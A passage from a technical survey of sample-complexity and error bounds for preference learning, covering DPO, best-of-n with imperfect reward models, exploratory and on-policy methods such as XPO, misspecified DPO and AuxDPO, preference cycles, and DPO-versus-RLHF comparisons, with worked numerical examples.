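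They also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm there is a problem with a coverage coefficient of at most C on which reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of

C · log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

samples, where N measures the size of the reward class. The result holds for small ε, for β below about 0.36 and for C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.1. Poor coverage of the optimal policy therefore multiplies the data requirement for every method, DPO included. The minimum in the formula also indicates when the fast rate applies: the target error must be smaller than β. A developer who uses a weak penalty and is content with a rough solution gains nothing from it.

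The upper and lower bounds in that paper measure coverage differently and don't quite meet. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the gap for problems with S prompts and A separate responses. They show that a version of KL-PCB has a shortfall of about SAC/(βn) when n exceeds SAC/β², and about √(SAC/n) otherwise. Matching lower bounds hold in both ranges up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses each, C = 5 and β = 0.1, the rate changes at about five million samples, where the shortfall is about 0.1. Ten times as much data reduces it to about 0.01, compared with 0.03 at the slower rate.

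These results change with the penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove 1/n rates for an objective with a forward KL penalty. Like the earlier results, these require single-policy coverage and a strong enough penalty. For χ² and similarly curved penalties, the 2025 paper proves a 1/n rate with no coverage condition and no pessimism. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the learned policy with the optimum of the χ²-penalised objective, which itself stays close to the reference policy wherever data are scarce. When Huang and colleagues measure a χ²-regularised policy by its true reward, the bound again depends on the coverage coefficient.

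### Which guarantees apply to DPO

Most of these results concern other algorithms. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the sizes of the model classes.

| Analysis | Method | Benchmark | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DPO | RLHF objective | global | C/√n |
| Xiong and colleagues | DPO with uncertainty margin | RLHF objective | single-policy | 1/√n |
| Huang and colleagues | χPO | expected reward | single-policy | √(C/n) |
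| Barla and colleagues | PEPO | RLHF objective | single-policy | √(C/n) or C/(βn) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | KL-PCB | RLHF objective | single-policy | C/(βn) |
| Ji and colleagues | KL-PCB | RLHF objective | single-policy | √(C/n) or C/(βn) |

A better bound for DPO follows from restricting its policies. Suppose the class consists of the tilted policies of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is the true reward. DPO is then the same as fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and tilting the reference by it, as Huang and colleagues point out. The intermediate policy in the 1/n argument can raise no response by more than exp(1/β), so if the data come from the reference model, the shortfall is at most

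(exp(1/β)/β) · ε,

where ε is the mean squared error on the data, after removing any constant for each prompt. Ji and colleagues list a bound with the same factor for the greedy method of Wu and colleagues, which also works without pessimism. DPO can therefore reach the fast rate without global coverage, but at a price that grows exponentially as β falls. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 220,000 at β = 0.1. To guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 at β = 0.1, the mean squared error would have to be below 0.0000005.

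Ordinary DPO training does not impose this restriction. At β = 0.1, it would require the log-ratios of any two responses to a prompt to differ by at most 10, or 0.1 per token for responses of 100 tokens. Nothing in the DPO loss keeps a network within that range on responses outside the training pairs.

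## Error bounds for methods that draw new responses

Training methods that draw new responses as they go are all called online, but the term covers two situations with different guarantees. In one, a reward model fitted beforehand scores the new responses. In the other, people (or an AI judge in their place) compare the new responses, and the learner refits to the new labels. Xiong and colleagues count RAFT, RSO and PPO with a fixed reward model as offline methods, because none of them collects new preference labels during training.

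New responses can still help when the reward model is fixed. RSO beat DPO in the RSO paper's experiments. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model may generalise better than a policy from the same number of comparisons. For example, judging whether a text is polite takes a much simpler function than writing a polite text, and even small models can judge politeness well. When a reward model scores new responses for training, the policy benefits from this better generalisation but also learns the reward model's errors.

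### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse how errors in the learned reward affect best-of-n on a single prompt in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. The true reward r and the learned reward r̂ lie between 0 and R, and ε_r is their mean squared difference on responses from the reference model. The paper compares best-of-n with a comparison policy by expected true reward, without a KL penalty. C is the average form of the comparison policy's coverage coefficient.

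No method can do very well if C is large. For every algorithm, however many responses it draws, some problem leaves it at least ¼√(C · ε_r) behind the comparison policy. For best-of-n, the loss is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/√ε_r)/n + √(n · ε_r),

provided n exceeds roughly C times the same logarithm. The left-hand term reflects the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's response, and it shrinks as n grows. The right-hand term is the cost of trusting r̂. Best-of-n raises no response's probability by more than a factor of n, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step behind χPO limits its average reward error to √(n · ε_r).

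Suppose R = 1, C = 10 and ε_r = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. At n = 10,000 the right-hand term reaches 1 and the bound is useless.

In a small example of this damage, the reference model gives a good response half the time, with true and learned reward both 0.9. Once in 10,000 draws, it gives a flawed response with true reward 0 but learned reward 1. All other responses have true and learned reward 0. The mean squared error of the learned reward is again 0.0001.

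| n | Flawed response returned | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 0.331 |

The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls sharply, and best-of-10,000 does worse than a single draw. The worst case for a given n is a milder, more common flaw that appears about once in n draws and that r̂ overrates by √(n · ε_r). Huang and colleagues construct problems where the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

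With the best choice of n, best-of-n has a loss of order (R · C · ε_r)^(1/3), and for every n there is a problem with modest C on which it loses about ε_r^(1/3). This is larger than the lower limit for all methods, which scales as √ε_r. With ε_r = 0.0001, ε_r^(1/3) is about 0.046 and √ε_r is 0.01.

Best-of-n does much better if the maximum form of the coverage coefficient is also small, because the left-hand term then falls exponentially in n. The natural example is a right-or-wrong reward, with the reference model conditioned on a correct answer as the comparison policy. This policy's probability ratio is the same for every correct answer, so the maximum and average coefficients are equal. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n then comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

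The same arithmetic applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning that copies the best-of-n distribution. If each round copies that distribution exactly, the effective n multiplies across rounds, so five rounds of best-of-4 with an unchanged reward model have the same reward-error term as best-of-1,024.

### A rejection rule that stops trusting the reward

In best-of-n, a larger n gives more chances to find a good response and also loosens the restraint on the policy. Huang and colleagues separate these effects in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the optimum under a χ² penalty of weight b, which is

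π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/b),

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Unlike χPO, a sampler can do without the added KL term. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n responses and find the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/b) averages 1 over them.
2. Go through a fresh batch of n responses and accept each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(R − λ).
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further draw if the filter accepts none.

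The acceptance probability rises linearly with the learned reward, whereas it rises exponentially for the tilted policy. In the example above, b = 0.007 gives λ ≈ 0.886. The target policy returns the flawed response 0.16% of the time, and the filter accepts about one draw in 16. Raising n from 1,000 to a million makes almost no difference, because the procedure stops at the first acceptance.

The loss is at most a constant times √(C · ε_r) + b · C + ε_r/b. Setting b = √(ε_r/C) makes all three terms equal, and the bound then matches the limit for all methods up to a constant. For C = 10 and ε_r = 0.0001, the loss is about 0.03 instead of 0.1.

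The procedure needs on the order of R√(C/ε_r) draws, or about 320 here compared with 100 for best-of-n. Some of this extra computation is unavoidable, because any method with fewer than about 1/√ε_r draws loses at least about 1/n on some problem. The parameter b is also hard to set, because its best value depends on C and ε_r, which nobody knows for a given prompt. For a fixed b, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large n, but performance that starts out better than the bound can still worsen towards it.

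Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 draws per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters was 5.6% less accurate than the unaided model, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-n was 13.1% more accurate than the unaided model and the pessimistic rule was 12.4% more accurate. The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best b they found but kept n at 8,192. Many of the differences across tasks were within the noise, which they attribute to the tasks' right-or-wrong rewards.

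### Smoothing the choice

Soft best-of-n offers another form of restraint, since it picks among n draws with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its loss in true reward, relative to the policy that maximises true reward, by

√ε_β · (√C_r̂ + √C_r) + R√(2 log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/n)) + β log C_r.

Here C_r is one over the reference probability of the truly best responses, and C_r̂ is the same quantity for the responses with the highest r̂. The error measure ε_β gives large errors extra weight. It approaches the mean squared error as β grows and the largest squared error as β goes to zero, which corresponds to ordinary best-of-n.

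No term in this bound grows with n, but the bound is high enough to be consistent with the result that large n hurts. In the flawed-response example, C_r̂ is 10,000 and the largest squared error is 1, so the bound for best-of-n exceeds 100, although no policy can lose more than 0.9. At β = 0.1 it is still above 34.

Smoothing works better than the bound suggests. In the same example, as n grows, the probability that soft best-of-n returns the flawed response approaches 0.05% at β = 0.1 but 81% at β = 0.01, so the protection depends on choosing β to suit the reward model's errors. Aminian and colleagues found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the damage. A judge model supplied the "true" reward in that test.

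### Iterative DPO: one policy exploits, the other supplies comparisons

New labels can correct a reward estimate where it is wrong. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons for Llama 2 and gathered about 1.4 million more during training. If an AI judge provides the labels, the learner converges to the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

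Xiong and colleagues analyse this process in rounds, with m new comparisons in each. The main policy exploits the current estimate. It is the tilted policy of the maximum-likelihood reward, always relative to the initial model, and DPO is one way to compute it. A separate policy, the enhancer, supplies the responses that the main policy's responses are compared with. Nobody deploys the enhancer, so it can be a poor policy as long as these comparisons are informative.

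The enhancer can be the reference model if the initial dataset already covers the directions in which the optimal policy differs from the reference. The theorem for this case requires an offline dataset about as large as all the online data, as Llama 2 had. Its explicit rate does not account for the coverage that online data add, so the theorem does not prove that collecting online data beats offline learning. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that it helps because, as the main policy approaches the optimal policy, its responses cover the optimal policy better than the old data did.

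Without a good initial dataset, the enhancer has to explore. It then maximises the uncertainty about its reward relative to the main policy's, subject to the condition that β times its KL from the main policy does not exceed that uncertainty. For a reward that is linear in d known features, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is about

d²/(γ²ε²),

where γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the allowed rewards. The coverage coefficient does not appear. The comparisons come in batches of d/(γ²ε²), over a number of rounds on the order of d log d (36 for d = 10).

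The proof counts the rounds in which uncertainty is large. If the uncertainty in a round is small, the main policy is already good. If it is large, the new batch reduces it, and this can happen only about d log d times because there are d independent directions. The theorem therefore guarantees that some round produces a good policy, but the developer has to find that round with validation data.

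For neural networks, developers use substitutes for this uncertainty calculation, such as an earlier checkpoint, a different sampling temperature, or best-of-n applied to the main policy. These produce varied pairs, but the theorem does not cover them.

### XPO: a bonus for leaving familiar responses

Exploration matters most when the reference model rarely produces good responses. Suppose the one-in-a-million example now has only two responses, and the rare one really does have reward 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the rare response almost every time, and the reference model falls short by 0.309. Ordinary online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, and a pair of identical responses contains no information, so it would need about 500,000 pairs before the better response was likely to appear.

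*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves a general version. For any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem on which online DPO probably stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Every response comes from the current policy, so stale data cannot be the cause.

The paper's method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one, ỹ, from the reference model. After each new label it minimises

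the DPO loss, summed over all comparisons so far, + α · Σ log π_θ(ỹ_i|x_i),

where the sum runs over the reference responses and α sets the size of the bonus. The extra term pushes down the probability of responses that the reference model typically gives.

This amounts to optimism about responses that nobody has compared yet. At the optimum, r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x), the best achievable value for the prompt. A policy that fits the comparisons but gives typical reference responses less probability therefore implies a higher best value, which it can reach only through uncompared responses.

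In the three-response example, comparisons of A and B alone do not determine the probability of C. The bonus raises that probability close to 1, so the next round almost certainly draws C. Labels comparing C with A or B then show how good C is, and the policy can move towards the correct probability of 0.529. If C were a bad response, the labels would lower its probability again.

After T comparisons, the best policy of the run has a shortfall of at most about

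(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T),

where V is a bound on the implicit reward and |Π| the number of policies in the class. C_cov, the coverability, is the lowest global coverage coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve for this policy class. It is at most 2 in the two-response problem, however rarely the reference model gives the better response. There is no factor exp(R/β).

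For text, the guarantee depends on how restricted the policy class is. If it contains every distribution over 100-token responses, C_cov is the number of such responses, about 10^470. The theorem also assumes exact minimisation of a loss that is generally not convex. According to the paper, this minimisation is likely to get harder as β falls. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and the bonus only lowers the probability of familiar responses. How the language model generalises determines which unfamiliar ones become more likely.

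### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that exploration bonuses are unnecessary. Their online algorithm also draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, but the current policy is just the tilted policy of the maximum-likelihood reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds is at most a constant times

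exp(1/β) · d_E · log(N · T),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E, the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can surprise a learner that has fitted all earlier data. Since the sum grows only logarithmically, the average shortfall falls almost as fast as 1/T. Reaching a shortfall of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, not 1/ε². They prove a bound of the same form for general preferences that no reward function can express.

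Greedy sampling works because exp(1/β) limits how far any candidate optimum can depart from the reference model. Responses that a candidate optimum often gives must also appear among the reference model's responses, so sampling from the reference model provides the exploration, but the error bound then includes the exponential factor.

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible responses, in which greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with an exploration bonus, though its cumulative shortfall was slightly higher. They set β = 1, where the exponential factor is negligible, so the simulations do not test the conditions under which XPO should help.

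### Two stages instead of one

A factor such as exp(1/β) matters less if it adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. Zhao and colleagues made the factor additive in their 2024 paper by sampling in two stages. The learner first gets labels for pairs from the reference model and fits a reward. It then gets labels for pairs from the tilted policy of that reward and refits to all the data.

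The first stage only has to estimate every reward to within about β. The tilted policy's probabilities are then within a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 of the optimal ones, so the second stage's data cover the optimum well whatever the reference model was like. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two stages need about

D²/β² + 1/(βε)

labels. D² measures how much larger a squared reward error can be on some response than on average under the reference model. This is a form of global coverage, and in the one-in-a-million problem it is about a million. But it does not multiply 1/ε, so further accuracy costs no more than it would with a perfect reference model.

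### Coverage that improves during training

Ordinary on-policy DPO has a similar advantage without a planned second stage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies the version in which each round draws n pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels and minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs, with the initial model as the reference throughout. The policies are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a vector of known features. The optimal θ is the vector of reward weights divided by β, so its length can be as large as a bound B of order R/β.

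Let C(s) be the worst coverage of the optimum by any policy whose parameters lie within distance s of the optimal ones. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the two policies. C(s) is at most e^(2s), so it falls quickly as the policy improves. If the current policy is at distance s, one round brings it to a distance s′ with

s′² ≈ K · C(s)/n,

where K collects the constants. Better coverage makes the next batch more informative, which improves coverage again.

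For example, if C(s) = e^(2s), the starting distance is 5 and n/K = 22,000, the successive bounds on the distance are 5, 1, 0.018 and 0.007. Drawing all three batches from the initial model gives a bound of 0.58 by the same formula. If the batches were a hundred times smaller, the first round would guarantee only a distance of 10, which is no improvement on 5, and later rounds would not improve the bound either. The batch size therefore has to exceed about K · C(B).

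Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from the initial model's responses. Such methods can need on the order of C(B)/a² labels to reach parameter error a, while on-policy DPO needs about B²/a² or C(B) · log(B/a), whichever is larger. They call this an exponential separation because C(B) is multiplied by 1/a² in the lower bound but only by log(B/a) for on-policy DPO.

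If the parameter error is a, the shortfall is at most βa². With B of order R/β, on-policy DPO therefore needs about C(B) + R²/(βε) labels for a shortfall of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound has the same form as the two-stage result.

The constants are far too large to be practical. With 10 features, rewards of at most 1 and β = 0.2, K is at least 7 million before a logarithmic factor, so the theorem requires more than 10^11 labels per batch. The qualitative advice may be more useful. If coverage improves fast enough, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between.

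The initial term C(B) is unavoidable for learners that rely on sampling good responses by chance. Kim and colleagues call it inevitable, citing the XPO paper's lower bound, but their own alternative method avoids it. In each of two rounds, this method draws half the comparisons from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads responses evenly over the feature directions. It needs about d/(βε) labels, regardless of coverage. However, computing the fixed distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, so the method can't be implemented literally for text.

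### Whether the results conflict

The table gives the number of labels for a shortfall of ε. It leaves out constants, logarithms, the sizes of the model classes and factors that depend only on R.

| Result | Responses compared | Labels | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, with exploration | current policy and enhancer | d²/ε² | linear reward, computable uncertainty |
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | current policy and reference | C_cov/ε² | low coverability, exact minimisation |
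| Wu and colleagues | current policy and reference | exp(1/β) · d_E/ε | rewards between 0 and 1, low eluder dimension |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | reference pairs, then fitted-policy pairs | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | reference covers all responses |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | two from current policy | C(B) + 1/(βε) | linear features, batches above the threshold |
| Kim and colleagues, designed sampling | half from current policy, half from design | d/(βε) | known features for every response |

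These bounds are compatible. XPO's lower bound implies that sampling without a bonus can fail for about exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is within the exp(1/β) that the greedy guarantee allows. "Provably efficient" in the greedy paper's title refers to growing data at a fixed β, whereas the argument for XPO concerns small β. On-policy DPO's threshold C(B) can be as large as exp(2R/β), so it does not rule out the failure either.

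If the complexity measures are similar, the greedy bound is better than XPO's when the target accuracy ε is below exp(−1/β). At β = 1 this threshold is 0.37, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee at almost any useful accuracy. At β = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.00005, so XPO has the better guarantee for any realistic target.

For a particular model, the probability that the reference model gives a good response matters more than exp(R/β). If it answers well once in a hundred draws, ordinary sampling soon finds a good answer at any β, and exploration adds little. If it answers well once in a billion draws, ordinary sampling would take far too long, and deliberate exploration could save many labels, though not necessarily computing time. Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage imposes a minimum running time on any algorithm that can access the reference model only by sampling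 from it, even when a few labels would be enough to identify the best policy.

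## Counterexamples in which DPO fails despite ample data

More or better-chosen comparisons would fix the failures described so far, which come from missing information. Other failures persist even when the data cover every response and labels are unlimited, because one of DPO's modelling assumptions is false. Either the policy class does not contain the tilted policy, or no reward function reproduces the labels.

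### A policy class that is too small

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse DPO with unlimited data when no policy in the class implies the true label probabilities. DPO then learns the implicit reward that best predicts the labels on average, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. This is a weighted projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the class can express.

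RLHF with an accurate reward model solves a different problem over the same policy class. By the shortfall identity, its optimum is the policy in that class with the smallest reverse KL from the tilted policy, which does not depend on the comparison counts.

The paper's example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The reference model is the uniform policy at θ = 0. Under the true rewards, y₁ and y₂ should both become more likely relative to y₃, but any change in θ that makes one of them more likely relative to y₃ makes the other less likely.

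Suppose nearly all comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. Their rewards differ by 1, so labellers prefer y₁ 73% of the time. The implicit reward gap between the two is βθ, and DPO matches the labels by setting βθ = 1, which gives θ = 0.1 at β = 10. The probability of y₂, the best response, falls from 0.333 to 0.301, y₁ becomes the most likely response, and the mean reward falls from 2 to 1.97. The table shows how the result at β = 10 changes with the mix of comparisons.

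| Policy | θ | Mean reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, only y₁ against y₃ | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, ten times as many y₁–y₃ pairs as of each other kind | 0.040 | 1.987 | 1.982 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| DPO, only y₂ against y₃ | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| RLHF optimum in the same class | −0.053 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

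DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once labellers compare y₁ with y₃ more than about 3.65 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. This threshold is the same for every β, because the labels determine only the product βθ. If labellers compare only y₂ with y₃, the policy moves in the right direction but so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

The reversal therefore requires some pairs to appear more often than others. If both responses were drawn independently from the uniform reference model, every pair would appear equally often, and DPO would come close to the RLHF optimum. When y₁ and y₃ are equally common in the data, DPO moves the wrong way only if y₂ makes up less than about 12% of the responses.

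The reference model here gives every response a probability of one third, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. They are correct, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove under global coverage. That guarantee also assumes that the fitted reward is accurate on the data, and this class contains no accurate fit.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DPO fails even when all pairs are equally common. In effect, it uses the same one-parameter class, but with rewards of 1 for y₁ and y₂ and 0 for y₃. Comparisons of y₁ with y₃ push θ up exactly as hard as comparisons of y₂ with y₃ push it down, so DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β. The RLHF optimum moves away from the uniform policy once β falls below 1/3. At β = 0.1 it gives one of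 the two good responses almost every time and scores 0.89 on the RLHF objective, against 0.67 for DPO.

Fresh data do not help in this example, because new draws from the uniform policy still produce all pairs equally often and the two pushes still cancel. Shi and colleagues prove that the gap remains even with a sampler designed to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective. The DPO loss has its minimum at the uniform policy. The RLHF gradient is also zero there, by symmetry, but for β below 1/3 the slightest disturbance moves the policy away.

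Both examples assume that RLHF has learned the true reward. A reward model restricted to the same one-parameter family would make the same errors as DPO. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution over them. But neither example shows how closely a large network can approximate the tilted policy.

### AuxDPO: extra freedom in the reward

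Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from what RLHF does in a restricted class when β is large. The optimum then lies close to the reference model, so they replace the expected reward by a linear function of the parameters and the KL penalty by a quadratic one. With θ₀ for the reference parameters, the optimum is approximately

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E_ref[r(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)],

where the average is over reference responses and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the KL grows in each direction. In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, the average is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* ≈ −1/(2β), or −0.05 at β = 10.

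The reward enters this formula only through one average. Adding an offset δ(y) to the reward therefore leaves the optimum unchanged if

E_ref[δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0.

Such offsets change how well a reward predicts the labels, but they don't change what the restricted policy should do. AuxDPO adds them to the DPO loss as extra trainable variables, one for each response in the data. The loss for a pair becomes

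−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)),

and training minimises it over θ and δ together, subject to the condition on δ. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that this part no longer distorts θ.

In the example, the condition requires y₁ and y₂ to have the same offset. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) then equal the implicit rewards (−0.5, 0.5, 0) plus the offsets (2.5, 2.5, 1). This sum fits every label probability exactly, so the comparison counts no longer matter as long as the comparisons link all three responses. The implicit rewards correspond to βθ = −0.5, so at β = 10, θ is −0.05, the value given by the approximation.

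The argument is reliable only for large β. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors in approximating the implicit reward and the RLHF objective both vanish as β grows. In their simulation of the example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50, which corresponds to β = 1. The exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 is about −1.0, so AuxDPO moves only half as far as it should. It raises the mean reward from 2 to 2.20, while the optimum reaches 2.42. AuxDPO still does much better than DPO, which has a mean reward of 1.90 in the same simulation with the uneven counts. Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1 is even further from the large values that the proofs cover.

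Large networks pose another difficulty because the condition on δ is one equation per trainable parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a few hundred thousand pairs has billions of equations and fewer than a million offsets, so in general only δ = 0 satisfies them all. The theory avoids this by giving an offset to every possible response, and possible responses far outnumber parameters. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty computed on each batch and add a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The theorem does not apply to this version, which is a heuristic inspired by it.

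The heuristic did well in their tests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as a theory about limited capacity would predict. None of these experiments includes a model trained by RLHF, so they don't show whether the offsets moved the policy towards the RLHF optimum or helped for some other reason.

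### Preferences that fit no reward

A larger network can repair a policy class that is too small, but not labels that violate the Bradley–Terry model. Write ℓ(a, b) for the log-odds that labellers prefer a to b. Wills and colleagues measure the violation by the curl, the sum that must be zero under Bradley–Terry:

ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃) + ℓ(y₃, y₁).

The triangle-curl is the squared curl averaged over prompts and over three independent draws from the data distribution. It is zero exactly when some reward function reproduces all the label probabilities on the responses the data cover.

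Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, so that each log-odds is 1, and the three responses are equally common in the data. Three independent draws are all different with probability 6/27, or 2/9, and the curl is then 3 or −3. If any two draws coincide, the terms cancel and the curl is zero. The triangle-curl is therefore 2/9 · 3² = 2, or 2c² for a cycle with log-odds c.

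As with a cycle of single labels, DPO returns the reference model, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Its average loss is 0.074 higher than the best possible predictor's.

Wills and colleagues prove bounds on this excess loss, which they call excess risk. For the best scores in a given class, it is at most

(approximation error of the class) + (triangle-curl)/24.

If all true and predicted label probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. In the cycle, the actual excess of 0.074 lies between the lower bound of about 0.024 and the upper bound of 0.083. The bounds are much further apart when preferences are strong. If each response in the cycle beat the next 99% of the time, the actual excess would be 0.42, and the bounds would be about 0.0007 and 1.76.

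Wills and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, the approximation error goes to zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl term does not change, and the lower bound shows that some loss does remain. This bound assumes clipped scores and label probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, so it does not cover labels that always agree. Another theorem adds an estimation error for finite data, which shrinks with more comparisons.

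These bounds all concern how well DPO predicts labels, not how good its policy is. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference, DPO returns the uniform policy, which is arguably the best answer available because no other policy beats it more than half the time. Cycles do more harm when the data are uneven. Suppose B makes up 60% of the responses in the data, and A and C 20% each. A's many wins against B then raise its implicit reward. After exact training, DPO gives A an implicit reward 0.76 higher than C's, although labellers prefer C to A 73% of the time.

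The triangle-curl is also positive when C beats B, B beats A and C beats A, each 73% of the time, even though this order is consistent. For evenly spread data, it is 2/9. DPO gets the order right but predicts win rates of 66% for the first two pairs and 80% for the third.

RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem, and the same bounds apply. Its reward model would also rank A above C in the uneven cycle, and policy optimisation would then train the policy to follow that ranking. Wills and colleagues note that their criterion applies to any method that represents preferences by score differences. A model that takes both responses as input can represent a cycle, but the problem returns when a developer turns its output into a single reward. RSO, for instance, scores each response against a baseline, so in the cycle C gets the highest reward if the baseline is A, but A does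 if the baseline is B.

### DPO or RLHF when one class is wrong

A small policy class hurts DPO more than RLHF with a good reward model, but the reverse happens when the reward class is too small. Shi and colleagues show this with their earlier example, in which y₁ and y₂ have reward 1 and y₃ has reward 0. They now allow every policy but require the reward model to score y₃ as the average of the other two. The best fit to the labels scores all three equally, so RLHF returns the uniform reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it recovers the tilted policy. At β = 0.1, RLHF scores 0.67 and DPO 0.96.

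The table gives their results for unlimited data and exact optimisation, measured by the RLHF objective.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the tilted policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equal |
| yes | no | RLHF at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| no | yes | DPO at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| no | no, but both classes express the same rewards | equal, and online DPO can beat both |
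| no | no, and one class expresses more rewards than the other | either can win |

Online DPO can do better in the fourth case because fresh responses change the weights of the projection. If a class can't fit the reward everywhere, it helps to fit it best on the current policy's responses.

Shi and colleagues argue that for language models the policy class is more likely to be inadequate than the reward model class. A reward model only has to score a complete response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by a factor that depends on the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's possible continuations. The policy must therefore learn how the reference model would continue as well as which responses are good. This fits the practice of pairing a small reward model with a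 large policy, in one case 6 billion parameters with 175 billion.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods on finite data. They assume rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. They measure the loss in expected reward without the KL penalty. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage factors, the bounds for n comparisons are

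RLHF: β · K + √(d_R/n), and DPO: β · K + d_P/(βn),

where K is the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference. RLHF can make its first term small by lowering β. DPO can't do so freely, because its second term grows as β falls. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which makes the second term √(d_P/n). With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the statistical terms are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

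Nika and colleagues also infer that DPO should perform better when the two dimensions are equal and n is large, because d_P/(βn) falls faster than √(d_R/n). This is doubtful because, if rewards and policies use the same features, the two methods fit the same logistic regression to the same labels and, with exact optimisation, return the same policy. Any difference between the bounds then comes from how they were derived.

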